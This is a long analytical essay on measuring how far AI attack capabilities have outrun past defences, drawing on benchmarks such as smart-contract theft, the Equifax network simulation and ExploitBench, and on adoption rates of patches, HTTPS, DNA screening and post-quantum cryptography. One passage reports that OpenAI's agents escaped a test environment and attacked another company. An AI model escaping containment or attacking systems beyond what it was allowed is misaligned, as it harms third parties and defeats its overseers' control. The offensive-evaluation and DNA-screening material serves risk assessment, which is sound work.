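Assessors can also test the experts' judgement. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, propose that historians write down specific predictions about what unopened records contain, with confidence levels, and score them once the evidence appears. They also suggest tournaments in which the organisers already know the answers. These methods cannot test a claim about something that never happened, but they can test the judgement behind it and the reconstruction of the old defences, such as how many machines were unpatched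 in a given year. If an expert cannot predict how quickly administrators contained the real attacks of 2003, assessors have little reason to trust that expert's view of how administrators would have handled a hypothetical one.

### The Morris worm

Exposure may be the hardest of the four choices. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program to measure the size of the network. A bug made it spread much faster than he intended, and it overloaded the machines it reached. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) puts the toll at some 6,000 machines within hours, or roughly 10% of the internet. No organisation existed to deal with it. System administrators, mostly strangers to one another, worked through the night, shared warnings by any channel they could find, and cut connections. FAI argues that they succeeded because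 a handful of them happened to know each other's phone numbers.

The defences of 1988 were very weak, measured by the share of the network that an attacker could disable. A student disabled part of the network by accident that year, so a 2026 system could presumably do far more on purpose.

Measured against a threshold of $1 billion in total harm, however, the internet of 1988 was extremely well protected because it was so small. If 6,000 machines were 10% of the internet, the whole of it had about 60,000, so no attacker, however capable, could have infected ten million. The network mainly served universities, laboratories and military sites, and the World Wide Web did not exist. The US General Accounting Office reported estimates of the worm's damage ranging from $100,000 to $10 million. If we take the top figure and assume that losses grow in proportion to infections, a worm that reached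 every machine would have cost $100 million, which is still well under $1 billion in today's money.

This does not change a matched year of 2005, because only a later year could replace it. But it makes the rate of advance harder to measure. An older AI system might be too weak to overcome the defences of 2003, while the internet of 1988 was too small for the required harm. That system would have no matched year, so the assessor would have no starting point for a trend.

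The defences of 1988 and the dependence of 2026 are hard to combine plausibly, because banks and hospitals would surely not have connected so much to a network that a student could bring down by mistake. Using the share of machines affected is simpler, and it suits a comparison of defences. A threshold for total harm needs a separate estimate of how much harm the same share would cause today.

Even the share of machines an attack affects can be a misleading measure of its importance. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, called this the most consequential hack since the Morris worm, although its target was one company.

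The worm also changed later defences. Alarm over it led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which began with four part-time workers. A much larger attack in 1988 would presumably have brought a larger reaction, which would have changed the defences of 1995. An assessor who considers several past years should therefore assume, for each one, that the system had not appeared in any earlier year.

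### Defences that grow weaker

The second premise, that later defences are stronger, fails for smallpox. The United States ended routine vaccination in 1972, and other countries followed as the disease disappeared. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Most people alive today have never had the vaccine, and protection has faded in many of those who have. The population of 2026 is therefore more vulnerable to smallpox than that of 1970.

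An AI-assisted attack that would have failed against the population of 1970 might succeed today, because the population has since lost the immunity that would have stopped it. An assessor who assumed that later years are always better protected could wrongly conclude that the attack would still fail.

Other defences against smallpox have improved. Laboratories can identify an outbreak faster, doctors have antiviral drugs, and the United States stockpiles enough vaccine for its whole population. Whether 1970 or 2026 is better protected therefore depends on how long defenders have to respond. In the first days of an outbreak, 1970 probably has the advantage because its immunity was already in place. Over several months, 2026 might do better if health services can deliver the vaccine quickly. Choosing whether to let defenders respond affects which year counts as better protected, as well as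 the matched year.

Part of the second premise is still defensible, because it only has to hold from the matched year to the present and an assessor can restrict it to one domain. "Remote attacks on widely used operating systems, 2005 to 2026" is a fairly good candidate. "Biological defences" is far too broad, because immunity, surveillance and treatment have changed in different directions.

Averaging a system's matched years across domains is unsafe. Suppose an invented system matches 2015 for attacks on widespread flaws, with a closing speed of 5.5, and 1998 for patient deception of chosen targets, with a closing speed of 4. The gaps are 11 and 28 years, so the crossings come after 11/5.5 = 2 years and 28/4 = 7 years, in 2028 and 2033. Averaging the inputs gives a gap of 19.5 years and a closing speed of 4.75, which puts a single crossing about 4.1 years away, in 2030. That is two years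 too late for the first danger and three too early for the second. Phrases such as "a 2005-level threat" are best avoided unless they name the kind of attack.

### A present tool in the hands of a past attacker

A different counterfactual, often used in debates about AI and biology, is whether the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo would have succeeded with biological weapons if it had had a modern AI model. The group tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, suggested in 2023 that AI could quickly fill gaps in knowledge like those that had held the group back.

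This supposition keeps a real attacker, with its known intentions, money and staff, and changes only one tool. Its great advantage is that nobody has to guess whether the attacker was willing. However, it provides no matched year, because the main obstacle was the group's own difficulty in making a weapon, and Japan's defences played little part.

Whether a present-day model would have helped Aum Shinrikyo depends on why the group failed. If it lacked written knowledge, a model that explains things well might have made the difference. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed members of the group for a 2011 study, put more weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work, and a chatbot may help less with that. A similar group today would already have search engines and online papers, so comparing the original group with the same group plus AI credits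 the model with some of what the internet had already added. Aum Shinrikyo is also a single case, and the people who cite it chose it because the attackers were unusually rich and determined.

### How a past event could have been worse

Insurers use counterfactuals more regularly. Their method, the downward counterfactual, comes largely from Gordon Woo of the risk-modelling company RMS. The analyst takes an event that happened, or nearly happened, and works out how it could have turned out worse. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, starts from the observation that actuaries treat the past as fixed, although it could have gone differently.

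*Reimagining history* (Lloyd's, 2017) describes an Air Canada flight that came in to land at San Francisco in July 2017. The pilot had lined up with a taxiway where four full aircraft were waiting, and broke off the landing about 30 metres above the ground. Had the landing continued, the plane would have hit one of them five seconds later. The incident caused no loss, so it does not appear in claims records, but a collision could have been the deadliest accident in aviation history.

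Insurers can add events like this to their records to set prices for rare disasters with little or no history of claims. Lloyd's also recommends the method for deciding how much risk to take on and how much capital to hold against bad years. It can also reduce a bias that rival models share because their modellers all rely on the same historical data, which reflects whatever good luck occurred in that period. In a statement published by Lloyd's, Woo adds that regulators can use the method to stress-test catastrophe models.

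Downward counterfactuals follow the minimal-rewrite rule far more closely than retrospective ones, because they change only some detail or piece of luck and leave the attackers, the defenders and their tools in their own year. They therefore cannot show what a new ability would add, but they can help establish how much harm was possible in a given year. A downward version of the Morris worm keeps the student, the bug and the 6,000 machines, and adds an instruction to delete files. The losses would have been higher than the 1988 estimates, perhaps by a wide margin, and an assessor would need an estimate of those higher losses before choosing a level of harm for that year.

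## Tests that set new systems against old defences

Assessors can test some old defences by running the attack instead of relying on expert judgement. A replay test sets a newer system against older defences that somebody has preserved or rebuilt. It is the most direct way to check the third premise, that the present system would overwhelm the defences of year m but not those of any later year. Military analysts were already running similar experiments in the 1990s.

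### The Battle of 73 Easting

On 26 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US cavalry regiment attacked a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm, near a map line called 73 Easting. The regiment destroyed the brigade and lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Stephen Biddle (1996) argued that American technology, which many observers credited for results like this, had such an effect only because the Iraqis made mistakes. His evidence came partly from a computer simulation of the battle, based on a minute-by-minute record of what each vehicle did. Analysts could remove a piece of American technology or correct an Iraqi mistake, then rerun the simulation.

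The regiment had 68 armoured vehicles. The runs covered two Iraqi mistakes and two technologies. The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind mounds of loose sand instead of digging them in, and their forward observers gave no warning of the attack. The technologies were thermal sights, which work through dust and darkness, and control of the air, which had led many Iraqi crews to leave their vehicles empty.

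| US technology | Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Both (as in 1991) | 2 |
| Full | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| Full | No warning only | 5 |
| Full | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Both | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Both | 40 |
| Full, but with a straggling formation | Both | more than 25 |

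Thermal sights saved about 14 vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes and about 37 when their only mistake was poor positions. When they made neither mistake, even the full set of technology could not prevent very heavy losses. Results from a matched year are likely to depend on the defenders' competence in the same way. An AI system might overwhelm careless organisations from 2015 but fail against careful ones from 2008, so a replay has to specify the defenders' competence as well as their year.

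In the one case that anyone could check, the simulation produced two American losses, close to the real figure of one. The other rows can't be checked this way and depend on assumptions. Apart from the two mistakes, Biddle's simulated Iraqis fought as well as Americans, so the "neither" row describes an almost perfect defence, which the real brigade could not have achieved just by digging deeper positions. US Army analysts who assumed shallower positions got results much closer to those with only one mistake corrected. Both sides also followed much the same movements in every run, whatever equipment they had.

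One critic, Daryl Press, answered with real battles from the same war, including one in which US Marines with older equipment beat the Iraqis easily. Biddle, in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), replied that the Marines were defending in that battle, which normally brings much lower losses than attacking. A simulation lets the analyst change the technology and keep everything else the same, which real cases don't allow because they differ in many ways at once.

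### A chess program on a 1994 computer

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated how old a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a strong modern program, and a mixture of older programs and slowed-down copies of itself. Stockfish's rating dropped to Kasparov's 2850 at about 68 million instructions per second, and an ordinary desktop computer of 1994 could manage 70 million.

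The margin is small, and Hippke estimates that converting speeds to years could introduce an error of up to two years. But even if the true answer is 1996, a desktop could have beaten the champion before the supercomputer did. Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, found that Stockfish still rated about 3,000 at the speed of a good 1997 desktop. That is about 150 rating points above Kasparov, which implies winning about 70% of the available points against him.

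Hippke limited how many positions the program could examine and worked out which older machine that corresponded to, rather than running it on a 1994 machine. The slowed-down program also kept a modern amount of memory, which very old machines lacked. A program based on a neural network, as today's AI models are, coped less well with slow hardware. The advantage of modern software also shrank on machines from before the early 1990s. A test that places a modern AI system in the past must likewise specify which other modern technology is available to it there.

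Still, the replay produced a year, with an error of only a year or two. Chess suits the method unusually well because its rules have not changed, ratings put all players on one scale, and games are easy to repeat. However, the test leaves out old programs running on new hardware. Hippke later looked for such results in a large public rating list and found none, as reported in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Without them, it is hard to say how much of the progress in chess came from better programs and how much from faster machines.

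### Contracts on a blockchain

Smart contracts may be the closest thing to chess in computer security. These programs hold and move cryptocurrency by fixed rules, with no staff involved. Their code is usually public, and the blockchain records their earlier states, so an experimenter can restore a contract exactly as it was before a theft. In late 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, assembled 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. They gave AI agents an hour with a simulated copy of each contract and counted an attempt as a success if the agent ended with more money than it started with. Each model had eight attempts per contract.

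They also reported separate results for thefts after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test in May 2026 with a newer set of thefts.

| Contracts | Models | Exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 405, robbed 2020–2025 | ten | 207 (51%) | $550.1 million |
| Robbed after the models' cutoffs in 2025 | Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together | 19 (56%) | $4.6 million |
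| The 20 robbed after 1 June 2025 | Opus 4.5 alone | 13 (65%) | $3.7 million |
| 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaw | Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 2 (0.07%) | $3,694 |
| 12 whose thefts became public after 1 January 2026 | Mythos Preview | 12 (100%) | $35 million |

The success rate was no lower after the cutoffs. The models solved 56% of the 34 later contracts and at most 188 of the 371 earlier ones, or 51%. If they had mostly been remembering old thefts, the rate would probably have fallen. This is only moderate evidence against memorization, because the later group is small and its contracts may have been easier.

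The dollar figures are less robust. Two contracts account for 92% of the takings after the cutoffs, and what an agent can steal depends mainly on how much money the contract holds. Xiao and colleagues found that takings doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, and Cheng and colleagues put the doubling time at 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. Those rates show that the models improved quickly, but do not measure how many years of defensive progress the improvement was equivalent to.

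The contracts span six years, but they cannot identify a matched year because Xiao and colleagues chose only contracts that had already been robbed. All of them had failed, including those from 2025, so the set cannot show whether typical contracts became safer. The test on 2,849 recent contracts avoids this problem. The agents found flaws in only two of them, and GPT-5's share of the search cost $3,476, nearly as much as it took from the contracts. Most of the contracts may have had no flaws to find, however, so the low number of flaws found does not measure the agents' skill either. To compare years, an experimenter would have to draw contracts at random from each year, whether or not they had been robbed.

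### The Equifax network

In 2017 attackers stole the personal data of more than 140 million people from Equifax, a US credit agency. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic simulated the breached network and nine others, each with 25 to 50 machines. Anthropic reports that six language models working unaided failed almost completely, with one model stealing a single file. The researchers then gave the models Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a general plan into specific commands. With it, models fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four more. Every model had at least partial success on the Equifax network.

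*Incalmo* (Singer et al., 2025) extended the experiment to 40 networks. Its system reached the most valuable data in 37 of them, and successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. The paper found that the toolkit mattered more than the size of the model. A later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stole all the simulated personal data from the Equifax network using only standard security tools.

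An assessor who tested the models without a toolkit in early 2025 would have concluded that they could not repeat the Equifax breach. The same models could do so once they had the right software, some of it written with these particular networks in mind. A matched year therefore applies to a model and toolkit together. If the assessor tests an old model without a toolkit and a new one with it, the measured rate of advance will include the work of the toolkit's programmers.

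Equifax's defences were also worse than was typical in 2017. The company left a publicly known flaw unrepaired for about two months, and the attackers were inside its systems for 76 days before anyone noticed. In that sense its defence vintage, the year whose standard it still met, was well before 2017. The simulated networks had no active defenders, but this is a smaller distortion for Equifax than it would be for a company that was watching its network.

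### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used a much harder target: V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Google pays $10,000 for a working attack on V8. Lee and Brumley preserved 41 vulnerable versions with their normal protections switched on. They gave each model a description of the flaw, a copy of the repair, and 300 turns to develop an attack. An automatic grader checked for up to 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code.

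In May 2026, Mythos Preview completed attacks on 18 of the 41 flaws. The eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code, but only GPT-5.5 completed an attack, on one flaw and with OpenAI's own agent software. Eatransform's *OpenAIのGPT-6 Astra、脆弱性の攻撃コード化ベンチマークで満点100%を記録* (2026) reports that by early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 78.5%. Epoch AI describes the usual score as the average share of the 16 achievements. The Decoder gives Mythos Preview's May score as 9.55 out of 16, or about 60%. If OpenAI used the same measure, the best score rose from about 60% to 100% in under four months.

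This is rapid progress against a single standard of defence. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench came to light in 2024 or later, so the benchmark tests defences from nearly a single period and cannot show how much harder V8 became to attack between, say, 2015 and 2024. For this narrow task, a perfect score sets only a lower bound on GPT-6 Astra's matched year, because the test includes no later defences that the model could fail against.

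A larger test, ExploitGym, has 898 repaired flaws in several kinds of software. Its operators can switch individual protections on or off, so they could run something like Biddle's experiments, removing each protection in turn. In the main runs, with the protections off and a two-hour limit, Cheng and colleagues report 157 successes for Mythos Preview, or 17%, and 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected defenders in November 2026, scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. In a separate test on known flaws in the Linux operating system, GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 working exploits, while GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166. The Linux comparison is the cleaner measure of improvement between models because OpenAI used the same supporting software for both.

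### When the model has read about the attack

Security researchers write a great deal about old attacks, and AI developers train their models on what people have written, so a model may have read a description of the flaw it is supposed to exploit, or even a finished attack. This problem, called training-data contamination, is a serious worry for the blockchain study because Xiao and colleagues took their contracts from a public collection that includes a script reproducing each theft.

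Contamination can also make models appear to improve faster than they do. Suppose an older model's training data end in early 2024 and a newer model's end in late 2025, and both attempt the same thefts from early 2025. Only the newer model could have read about the thefts, so it might score higher even if the two were equally skilled. An assessor would then conclude that the matched year had advanced, overestimate the closing speed and set the forecast date too early.

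Restricting the test to attacks after the cutoff removes the most obvious route for this kind of memory, but there is still some doubt about where the cutoff lies. The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* gave 17 successes in 34 contracts and $4.5 million for the blockchain study, with March 2025 as the only cutoff. The study now reports 19 successes and $4.6 million, and uses June 2025 for Opus 4.5. A later theft may also exploit the same mistake as an earlier one, because programmers often copy one another's contracts. Xiao and colleagues accept that some risk of contamination remains, which is one reason they tested the 2,849 contracts with no known flaw.

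The split creates a worse problem for a retrospective counterfactual, which asks about old defences, because it keeps only attacks from after the model's training cutoff. It discards 371 of the 405 contracts and keeps none from before 2025. Under the same rule, a 2026 model could not be tested on any attack from 2005.

Old flaws first published after the cutoff, like the one in OpenBSD, are the best way round this problem, but they may be too few or too unusual to represent a whole year's defences.

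Experimenters can also make memorised answers less useful. Lee and Brumley's grader changes hidden details of the target between rounds, and gave no credit to 429 submissions that relied on fixed values. The two saw models recalling general techniques, much as a human expert would, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex, so the model is unlikely to have read the plan beforehand.

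There is more reason to doubt the later scores, because Lee and Brumley have published the test environments and the transcripts of the public models' attempts, and developers may have trained subsequent models on them. OpenAI partly addressed this by testing GPT-6 Astra on flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Eatransform reports that the model also completed attacks on these flaws much more often than the previous model did. The improvement therefore seems real, though the perfect score may exaggerate it.

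A third option is to keep the test private. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* uses 100 unpublished exercises on websites and related services, and gives the models no source code or hints. On 25 November 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 12, though it scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. Memorisation might explain part of that difference, but the two tests set very different tasks, and the lack of source code and hints could easily explain more. An experimenter could build private exercises in the style of an earlier year, but they would only test models against an imitation of that year's defences.

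### What a replay leaves out

None of the tests above includes defenders who respond. This matters little in the blockchain study, where a theft is over in seconds, but the defenders' response could decide the outcome of an attack that moves through a company's network.

Attackers also usually have less information than the models in these tests are given. ExploitBench supplies the patch and the full source code, which reveal where the flaw is. This reasonably approximates an attack on an organisation that has not yet installed a published patch. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who has to find both an unknown flaw and a way through an unfamiliar network. Lee and Brumley also leave out the work of making an attack useful and reliable outside the laboratory, and warn against reading their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

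Then there is the cost of being caught. The blockchain study counts a contract as exploited if any of eight attempts succeeds, and ExploitBench takes the best of three runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%. Now suppose that every failed attempt carries a 50% chance of discovery, after which the defenders shut the attacker out. If p is the chance of success and d the chance that a failure leads to discovery, then an attacker who keeps trying succeeds with probability

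p / (p + (1 − p)d),

which is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%. The attacker's skill is the same in both cases. A score that allows free retries could thus give a much later matched year than a realistic attack would. The distortion should be smaller for reliable attacks, and Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the flaws it could exploit at all.

Some omissions favour the attacker, but others make the tests understate what real attackers could do. An hour per contract, or the $204 that an average Mythos Preview run cost on ExploitBench, is a tiny budget for a serious criminal group, let alone a state. Real attackers can also choose the weakest of thousands of organisations, while a replay gives them one target. Nobody has measured the size of the errors in either direction, so it would be unwise to assume that they cancel.

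Epoch AI mentions that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and was released publicly without leading to a catastrophe. This is some evidence that high scores do not translate directly into damage, although the lack of a catastrophe may also reflect the developer's safeguards or a shortage of willing attackers.

### A test that could measure a matched year

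No published study appears to have measured a matched year. A test that did so would need preserved environments from several years and several generations of AI models, with the same task and budget throughout. It would produce a grid of success rates, one for each model against each year's defences. In an invented example, the task is to take control of a standard company server, and a system overwhelms a year's defences if it succeeds at least half the time.

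| AI system from the start of | 2005 defences | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 75% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| 2025 | 90% | 65% | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| 2026 | 100% | 90% | 70% | 40% | 10% |

The 2024 system has a matched year, m, between 2005 and 2010, and the 2026 system has one between 2015 and 2020. If m moved from 2005 to 2020 in those two years, the closing speed is 6.5 and the crossing comes in late 2026. If it moved only from 2010 to 2015, the closing speed is 1.5 and the crossing comes in 2033. Five-year steps are too coarse for a useful forecast, and an assessor would do better to spend the budget on extra environments around the point where success rates fall below half.

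Testing on few targets also makes the matched year uncertain. With 40 servers for each year, about as many as ExploitBench has flaws, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 65%. The true rate for the bottom row, measured at 40%, might therefore be above half, which would make the matched year 2020 or later.

The servers should be a random sample of those in use in each year, including badly maintained ones, since a sample of known victims would make every year's defences look weaker than they were. The experimenter could write rules for the defenders based on how quickly real administrators detected and stopped intruders at the time, and end each attempt when those administrators would have. It would be worth running each environment with both careful and careless defenders, given how much Iraqi mistakes mattered at 73 Easting.

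An experimenter could test whether later defences are stronger by sending a control group, either the same human attackers or the same fixed attack software, against every environment. If the control group did better against the 2015 defences than the 2010 ones, the later defences would not be stronger for that task, and matching a system to a single year could be misleading.

Lee and Brumley limit the number of turns, because prices and speeds differ so much between AI companies that a limit on money or time would penalise some models for reasons unrelated to ability. A turn limit is sensible for comparing models, but the definition of "overwhelming" includes a stated budget, and a criminal's budget is measured in money and time. The experimenter should probably report money and time as well as turns.

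ExploitBench suggests that the running costs would be manageable. Testing three systems against 40 servers from each of five years, with three attempts at each server, would take 1,800 runs, fewer than the 2,337 that Lee and Brumley carried out. At $204 a run, the total would be about $370,000. Preserving the environments may be harder. Rebuilt software tends to behave differently as its supporting components change, so an attack that works today can fail later for incidental reasons. Lee and Brumley prevented this by fixing every component to its version on a particular date. Researchers would have to reconstruct the company servers of 2005 from archives, and someone should also be preserving the servers of 2026. The older AI models need preserving too, because developers withdraw them, and without them researchers cannot repeat the measurements used to calculate the rate of advance.

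## How slowly defences spread, and why one year contains many generations of them

Some servers in use in 2026 have every current protection, while others have not been updated for years. "The defences of 2026" therefore include several generations of defences. To estimate how many systems have each generation, an assessor needs to know how quickly defences spread.

### The shape of an adoption curve

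An adoption curve plots, over time, the share of those who need a defence that have it in place. It usually looks like a stretched S. A few organisations adopt the defence early, most follow within a fairly short period, and the remainder take much longer. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic,

a(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the share that will ever adopt, t₀ is the midpoint (the date when adoption reaches half of L), and k measures how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of L takes about 4.4/k years. If k is 1 per year, that is a little over four years, and if k is 0.2 it is 22.

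The formula assumes that adoption slows down at the end as quickly as it sped up at the start, which probably underestimates how long the last adopters take. Real curves often have a long tail of systems that nobody will update until they break. L is also hard to estimate from early data, because at 10% adoption a curve that will end at 100% looks much like one that will stall at 60%.

A defence lead time is the time from the start of a defensive effort until a chosen share of targets is protected. It is important to state that share, because protecting half of all targets may take a small fraction of the time needed to protect 95%.

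### Repairing known flaws

Installing a software patch is among the quickest defences to adopt. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the US telecoms company Verizon, found that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The sample covered more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to repair, up from 11.

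The security company Qualys supplied some of the data behind these findings. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes repair records for more than a billion cases, counting each flaw on each machine as a separate case. In 2025, 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no near-term prospect of repair. Yet the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it was nine days.

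The figures of nine days and 43 days can both be right, because an organisation has fully repaired a flaw only when it has fixed the last affected machine. Suppose each machine independently has a 50% chance of repair in every nine-day period. By day 43, the chance that a machine is still vulnerable is 2^(−43/9), or about 3.6%. An organisation with 19 affected machines would then have a roughly even chance of having fixed them all (0.964¹⁹ ≈ 0.5). Repairs to real machines are not independent, and the number 19 is chosen to fit, but the example shows why the last few unrepaired machines matter so much to an attacker who needs only one way in.

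The share of cases still open can also fall while the number of vulnerable machines grows. Over the four years of Qualys's data, cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. The share still open at day 28 fell from about 45% to 35%, but the backlog grew sixfold, from 31 million to 184 million. Abbasi concludes that repair at human speed has reached its limit. Qualys sells tools for this work, which is a reason for some caution, but its commercial interest does not easily account for the backlog.

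The security firm Mandiant, which Google owns, tracks the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. This average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates it at −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch was released. A few very early attacks can lower this average a lot, and it excludes flaws that nobody ever exploits. Still, for many of the flaws that matter, nobody has installed the patch when the attacks begin.

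A late patch may not remove an intruder who is already inside. Kutscher describes malware on routers and similar devices that routinely survives standard clean-up, with some intruders staying for nearly 400 days. The share of patched machines therefore somewhat overstates the share that is safe.

WannaCry is the best-known case of an attack that exploited a flaw after a patch was available. Microsoft released the patch for supported versions of Windows on 14 March 2017, and the worm began to spread 59 days later, on 12 May. It disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. NotPetya used the same flaw on 27 June, 105 days after the patch was released, when WannaCry was already widely known.

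Faster patching would have helped, but if organisations in 2017 had matched the pace in Qualys's 2025 data, between 9% and 35% of affected machines might still have been vulnerable on day 59. The comparison is rough because Qualys counts from the day CISA lists a flaw, not the day the patch is released.

The victims' computers were also out of date by very different amounts. A Windows 7 computer that lacked only the March update met the standard of February 2017 and was three months out of date. Microsoft had ended support for Windows XP in 2014 and released a public patch for it only after the outbreak had begun. A year is therefore a coarse unit for measuring how current patches are, because a few weeks can decide whether an attack works.

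### Web encryption and logins

Defences that require many parties to change their systems spread over decades. HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, dates from 1994. Firefox users did not load half of their pages over it until early 2017, after free certificates had made switching easier and browser warnings had discouraged delay. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses data from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. It reports that 95.1% of requests used HTTPS in the third quarter of 2026, up from 94.0% a year before. The unencrypted share fell by about a fifth in that year, and at that pace would take more than three years to halve.

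Without such pressure, adoption can stall when the old system still works and the benefits of switching depend on whether others switch too. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, is an example, though it is not mainly a defence. It dates from the 1990s, but heise online's *Cloudflare Report* put it below a third of requests worldwide in 2025, and TechnologyChecker reports that its share fell slightly over the following year, from 31.3% to 29.5%.

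Adoption of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, can be uneven even though most security staff already understand it. Verizon studied companies that supply services to other organisations and whose cloud accounts had multifactor authentication missing or badly set up. The companies fixed half of the 7,513 problems within a month, but only 23% of them fixed all of theirs. Fixing half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

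### Screening of DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Providers formed an industry group to promote screening in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 providers orders containing sequence from the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 fulfilled them.

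Some of the 36 providers may have screened the order but missed the sequence, or may have trusted the customer. If so, the usual measure of adoption, which counts the providers that have a screening system, would greatly overstate how much protection exists.

Screening DNA orders also differs from patching software in how partial adoption affects risk. A patched computer is protected from that flaw whatever its neighbours do, and it slightly protects them too, since a worm that tries addresses at random spreads more slowly when fewer machines are vulnerable. But a malicious customer can go to a DNA provider that does not screen, so the risk depends more on the least careful provider within reach than on the average one. If 95% of providers screened perfectly and the other 5% were easy to find, such a customer could get DNA almost as easily as if nobody screened.

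### The move to post-quantum cryptography

The largest change of defences now under way is in encryption. Much of the cryptography on the internet relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography relies on problems that should be hard for both quantum and ordinary computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for post-quantum designs in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. The other two provide digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software.

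Post-quantum encryption has spread quickly on the user's side. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) reports that support grew from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026. Browser makers achieved most of this through updates, as heise online notes, so a few companies could make the change for billions of people.

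If everyone eventually adopts, the logistic formula gives k ≈ 1.8 per year for this growth, and 90% adoption in early 2027. TechnologyChecker's figures for all requests, including those from bots, rise only from 32% to 57% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, which gives k ≈ 1.0 per year and 90% adoption in mid-2028. Each estimate uses just two data points, so neither is very reliable, but the choice of what to count shifts the date by more than a year.

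Adoption is much lower among the servers behind the websites. When Cloudflare does not already hold a copy of a page, it fetches the page over a second connection from the customer's own server, called the origin. About 10% of origins supported post-quantum key agreement in February 2026, up from less than 1% at the start of 2025. The true share is somewhat lower, because Cloudflare's scanner tests only servers that already support TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's encryption protocol. If support on the two connections were independent, a page fetched from its origin could have post-quantum protection on both in only 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of cases.

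Government deadlines for adopting post-quantum cryptography are several years away. A 2022 memorandum set the earlier federal target of 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a White House executive order of 22 June, requires agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. National security systems are handled separately. Private operators of critical infrastructure get help with their plans, but the order sets no deadline for them.

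On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) called on the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other agencies attributed the new urgency partly to discoveries disclosed by AI companies, which affected some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). A day later, Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline for completing the migration from 2029 to 2027.

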